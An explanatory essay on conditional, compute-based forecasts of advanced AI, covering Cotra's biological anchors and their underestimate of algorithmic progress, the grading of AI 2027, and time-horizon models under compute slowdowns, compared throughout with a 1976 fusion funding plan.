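Many forecasts of advanced AI have the same form as the 1976 fusion plan, with computing power in place of money. Forecasters predict that AI will reach some level of ability by a certain date if developers keep training models with more computation. Congress never paid for Logic III, but AI companies have bought computing power about as fast as forecasters assumed, or faster, so people can already check parts of these forecasts that nobody can check in the fusion plan.

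### From dollars to a date

The basic quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar.

Researchers also keep finding better ways to train models, so a new model can match an older one with fewer operations. Forecasters usually treat that saving as if it were extra hardware:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

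Forecasters who base AI timelines on computing power estimate how much effective compute a given AI ability requires. The forecast date is the year in which the largest training run reaches that requirement.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated on November 5, 2026, supplies two of the growth rates. The cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, they give 5.2-fold growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch reports. Suppose algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, and some ability requires a million times the effective compute of the largest run at the end of 2026. (The million is invented.) In powers of ten, the wait is

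6 / (0.54 + 0.17 + 0.48) = 5.0 years,

so the forecast date is the end of 2031.

Now halve the growth of spending, so that it takes twice as long to double. Spending then rises 1.87-fold a year, and the wait becomes

6 / (0.27 + 0.17 + 0.48) = 6.5 years.

The date moves to mid-2033. The delay is only eighteen months because chips and algorithms keep improving at the old rate. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so slower spending might slow algorithmic progress too. If that progress slows in proportion to training compute, the wait is 8.1 years and the date moves to early 2035.

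### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known AI forecast based on computing power, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knew how much computation was needed to train such an AI, so she based her guesses on biology.

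Her main calculation started with a model that performs about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. The training requirement is then

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

A network of that size would need roughly 10¹³ examples. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon, is how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. If one second is enough, training takes about 10²⁹ operations. If each example takes a year, it takes about 3 × 10³⁶. After allowing for uncertainty in every term, Cotra got medians from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, depending on the horizon. She combined these with three other biological comparisons:

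| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain as a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
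| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

Cotra then gave almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ operations, about what DeepMind had used to train its game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if 10²³ operations were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

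On the supply side, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it neared 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that operations per dollar would double every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her model gave a 46% chance that enough compute would be attainable by 2050, and her own median date for transformative AI was 2050.

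In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had decided that AI could be transformative without being able to do most scientific work, as long as it could automate AI research. That seemed possible with short-horizon training, which needs far less compute. Progress had also been faster than she expected.

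ERDA gave a date for each level of funding and left the choice of level to Congress. Cotra predicted the spending herself, so if companies had spent far less than she expected, the error would have been partly hers. Her date was still conditional, because she did not try to model outside events, such as new regulation, that might halt normal progress.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still thought the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. That is reasonable when the computing requirement spans many orders of magnitude, but it also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, since arrival in either 2030 or 2060 could fall within the bounds.

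### The input that Cotra got wrong

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared that model's assumptions with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applied Crox's findings to Cotra's report as well:

| Growth per year | Forecast | Actual |
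|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

(The 2.8 is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms.)

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. They didn't account for longer training runs, which explains some of the shortfall in the first row. Errors about algorithms make up about three-quarters of the total error, measured in powers of ten.

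Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize for it directly, as they can for a narrow test. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress is faster on harder tasks, varying about tenfold with difficulty, so she had adjusted in the wrong direction. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

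A simplified version of the model shows what the error did to the dates. Start with 10²³ operations in 2020, and let effective compute grow at a constant rate:

| Requirement | Reached at 3.6x a year | Reached at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ (short horizon) | 2034 | 2028 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (midway) | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10³⁸ (long horizon) | 2047 | 2035 |

Cotra's dates were later, partly because her model had spending growth slow after 2025. But the table shows that an error in the growth rate can matter as much as a huge uncertainty about the computing requirement. At the faster rate, raising the requirement by seven orders of magnitude delays the date by only seven years.

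Crox also put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, which changed the predicted date to 2030. Climate scientists make the same kind of correction when they put actual emissions into an old model. Astral Codex Ten notes that the result matches current opinion and takes this as a good sign for the method. The match is weak evidence, though, because current opinion is also a forecast that hasn't been checked against events. Nobody has tested the requirement itself, and the blog concedes that Cotra's average across the anchors may have been "just good luck".

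Some early criticisms of Cotra's model look correct in hindsight. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two casually chosen numbers, such as those for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have been ranges. The model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

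Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that a new approach to AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. As of early 2026, Astral Codex Ten saw no such approach. If current forecasts hold, Yudkowsky was right that the date would probably be earlier than 2050, but the reason was faster progress within the existing approach.

### Whether ability has kept pace

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for AI progress, in April 2025. Its predictions came due much sooner than Cotra's. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute was mostly on schedule, so slow compute growth cannot explain most of the shortfall:

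| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Substantial gain | Behind, mainly because the group lowered its estimate of the starting point |

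The exception in the first row matters because a defender of the scenario could use it to say that the scenario's condition had partly failed. The group's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But the group called its own uncertainty "extremely wide". Companies keep these figures secret, so outsiders have to guess how much compute went into a model released last year. That makes the condition harder to check than fusion funding in 1985, which is on the public record.

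The grades also depend on the grader's choices. Averaging over the fifteen numerical predictions, seven of which were about compute, gives 75% of the predicted pace, but the group averaged over categories, which gave the lower figure. Progress on another measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, was 104% of the pace in the group's underlying model but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. People who cite the 104% should mention that the published graph showed a faster prediction.

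The group then used the results to revise its dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group revised the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Fusion planners had few such results to work with, because each step in their plan took six or seven years.

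In more recent data, AI ability has grown faster than compute alone would suggest. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no comparable jump in 2024.

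A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in September 2024 would have expected a gain of about 12 points in two years, but the actual gain was about 28. The forecast of ability would have been much too low even though compute grew as expected. Part of the error comes from counting only training compute, since reasoning models also use more compute when they answer questions, and part comes from new training methods.

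### What a slowdown in compute would do

So far the companies have kept spending. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

There are some signs that training compute could soon grow more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, roughly the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. Excluding the growth from longer runs, the computing power used by the largest runs is still growing about 3.6-fold a year. If chip sales keep growing only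 2.5-fold a year, those runs will need a rising share of the world's chips, which cannot continue forever. Epoch still thinks current trends can last through 2030, since developers could build larger clusters or train across several data centers.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in the growth of computing power would affect AI ability. It measures ability by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

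In their model, the horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*. If the relationship is a power law, then

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*),

where *γ* measures how strongly the horizon responds to compute. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. In the long run, *A* then grows in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the horizon grows in proportion to total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon, which would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

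They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028:

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years later |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years later |

Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches them later, after more years of slow growth. The 2029 date agrees with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's trend. The paper extends the trend from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and places one-month tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release. It predicts that limits on compute will slow progress "somewhat" and that extra investment in algorithms will make up part of the difference.

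In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute, so better algorithms can do little to make up for slower compute growth. They also tested a version that counts researchers' work. In that version, when compute growth halved but staff kept growing, horizon growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%. The model would fail more seriously if AI began doing the research itself and improved algorithms quickly without more compute. They explicitly exclude that possibility and say their forecast holds only until it happens.

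The historical record can't settle how much compute matters. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates, so anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would fit about as well. According to Astral Codex Ten, the horizon trend also bent around 2024, which a model built on constant growth does not explain. A slowdown in compute growth would be a much better test. If compute growth halved and the horizon kept doubling every seven months, the model would be wrong.

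### Scaling laws as conditional forecasts

Researchers can forecast how a large AI model will perform by training several smaller models in the same way with different amounts of compute and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. They also decide how much compute the larger model gets, so the forecast's condition about compute is always met, and nobody can blame a wrong prediction on missing compute.

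Whitfill and colleagues estimated how time horizon grows with compute in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method stays nearly the same while the compute varies, over about four orders of magnitude in total. They estimated the exponent *γ* at about 0.454, so ten times the compute should make the time horizon 10^0.454 = 2.8 times as long. After they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the families. These models already existed, so the 95% measures how well the line fits known results. Training a larger model by the same method would test the estimated 2.8-fold increase.

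A close fit still leaves a lot of uncertainty about dates. The results level off slightly for the largest models, so Whitfill and colleagues also tried a curve that bends. It explained 97% of the variation, compared with 95% for the original curve. With the bent curve, a compute slowdown delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

Most scaling laws predict loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is only an indirect measure of useful ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the rest. An error of 1%, or 0.02, in the predicted loss would then correspond to an error of a factor of about 1.6 in the compute needed. If compute grows fivefold a year, that shifts the date by only about three months.

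But the scaling law does not show what loss a model needs to do a scientist's job. Cotra's median estimates of the compute required ranged over seven orders of magnitude, a gap that takes ten years to cover if compute grows fivefold a year. A researcher can therefore predict next year's loss almost perfectly and still be a decade off about when a model will gain a particular ability.

### How the AI case differs from fusion

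| | Fusion plan of 1976 | Compute-based AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Congress paid 29% of Logic III by 1998 | Compute grew about as fast as assumed, or faster |
| Record of the condition | Published appropriations | Mostly outside estimates |
| Checkpoints | A few machines, years apart | New models and test results every year |
| Who pays | Government, for a distant national need | Companies, for revenue and an advantage over rivals |
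| Other main cause of progress | Plasma physics and engineering | Better algorithms |

The fusion planners' date can't be scored because the funding it depended on never came. AI forecasters mostly no longer have that excuse. In 2022, Cotra gave a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2030. If it does, her forecast will get a Brier score of 0.72, which is very poor. If it doesn't, the score will be 0.02. Provided that computing power keeps growing until then, she can't blame either result on a lack of it.

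Private investment also makes more money available for AI than the fusion plan called for. Logic III would have cost roughly $55 billion to $75 billion at 2024 prices, depending on the price index. Anthropic alone spends that much on compute in less than two years at its late-2026 rate. Companies spend on this scale because each generation of models brings in customers and investors, whereas a fusion program seeking money from Congress would have had nothing to sell until it built a power plant.

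Because AI funding also depends on results, the probability of an AI advance if computing power keeps growing differs depending on whether the growth is treated as a cause or as evidence. Investors will probably keep funding fivefold growth only if models keep improving. "If compute keeps growing until 2030, AI will be able to do most research" can therefore be likely partly because continued growth would be a sign that models had kept improving. A government deciding whether to subsidize data centers needs the probability that AI would reach that level if the government caused the growth, which is lower.

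Fusion's main technical surprise was that heating the plasma worsened its confinement, which made progress harder. Algorithms have so far had the opposite effect in AI, as researchers have found ways to get more from each operation. This gain is hard to measure. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold. If a forecast comes true early, it may therefore be impossible to tell whether its compute estimate was right or better algorithms made up for an error.

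Exponential growth also makes AI forecast dates far less sensitive to errors in the estimated computing requirement. In the example at the start of this section, doubling the requirement delays the ability by three months. If Logic III had cost twice as much as ERDA estimated and Congress had kept paying the same average amount each year, the delay would have been 21 years. But if companies spent the same amount every year and chips and algorithms stopped improving, AI forecasts would become as sensitive to cost estimates as ERDA's forecast was.

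### When adoption sets the pace

Some people expect AI's effects to depend more on how quickly businesses and governments adopt models than on what the models can do. Companies have to reorganize work, regulators have to approve new uses, and customers have to trust the results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, it took about 20 years after personal computers became invaluable for most jobs before most workers used them. The post gives a 25% chance that the same gap will be under three years for AI, and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. The gap could be short partly because very capable AI might help organize its own adoption.

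Cotra's main calculation estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model, but it defines transformative AI by its impact on the world. If developers train such a model in 2030 and its economic effects take ten more years, a forecast of 2030 is right about the capability and ten years early about the impact. ERDA's plan had a similar gap, since private companies would still have had to build and sell commercial reactors after the DEMO. A forecaster should say which event the date refers to, because slow adoption is a good reason to expect later economic growth but doesn't excuse a forecast if the model itself failed to appear.

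More compute can also make adoption easier by letting companies serve more users. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. Capacity limits how much work AI can do, but adding more doesn't make hospitals or courts willing to use AI.

### If compute growth stalled

Suppose a forecaster writes at the end of 2026 that AI will be able to do some job by the end of 2031, provided that training compute grows fivefold a year. Spending growth then halves, and AI still can't do the job by that date. Because the forecast stated the growth rate, the forecaster has a legitimate excuse if independent estimates, such as Epoch AI's, show that compute fell well short of it. Those estimates are rougher than a record of fusion appropriations, so the forecaster should say in advance whose estimates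 will be used to judge the forecast.

A slowdown in compute growth should excuse only as much delay as the forecaster's own model predicts. In the first version of the earlier example, halving the growth of spending accounts for eighteen months of delay. If the ability is still missing in 2036, about two and a half years remain unexplained. A forecaster who believes that less compute also slows algorithmic progress can attribute about three years to the slowdown, but must include that effect in the model beforehand. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons, so other people can do this calculation without the forecaster. ERDA published nothing comparable for fusion.

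The reason for the stall also matters, as with the fusion cuts. A chip shortage caused by a war would be little evidence for or against the forecast, but if investors stopped paying because new models kept disappointing them, that would be evidence that the forecast had underestimated the computing power needed.

If compute stalled but AI still reached the ability by 2031, perhaps because AI systems had begun to improve their own algorithms, that would count against the compute model. Given the compute that companies actually used, the model would have predicted a later date.
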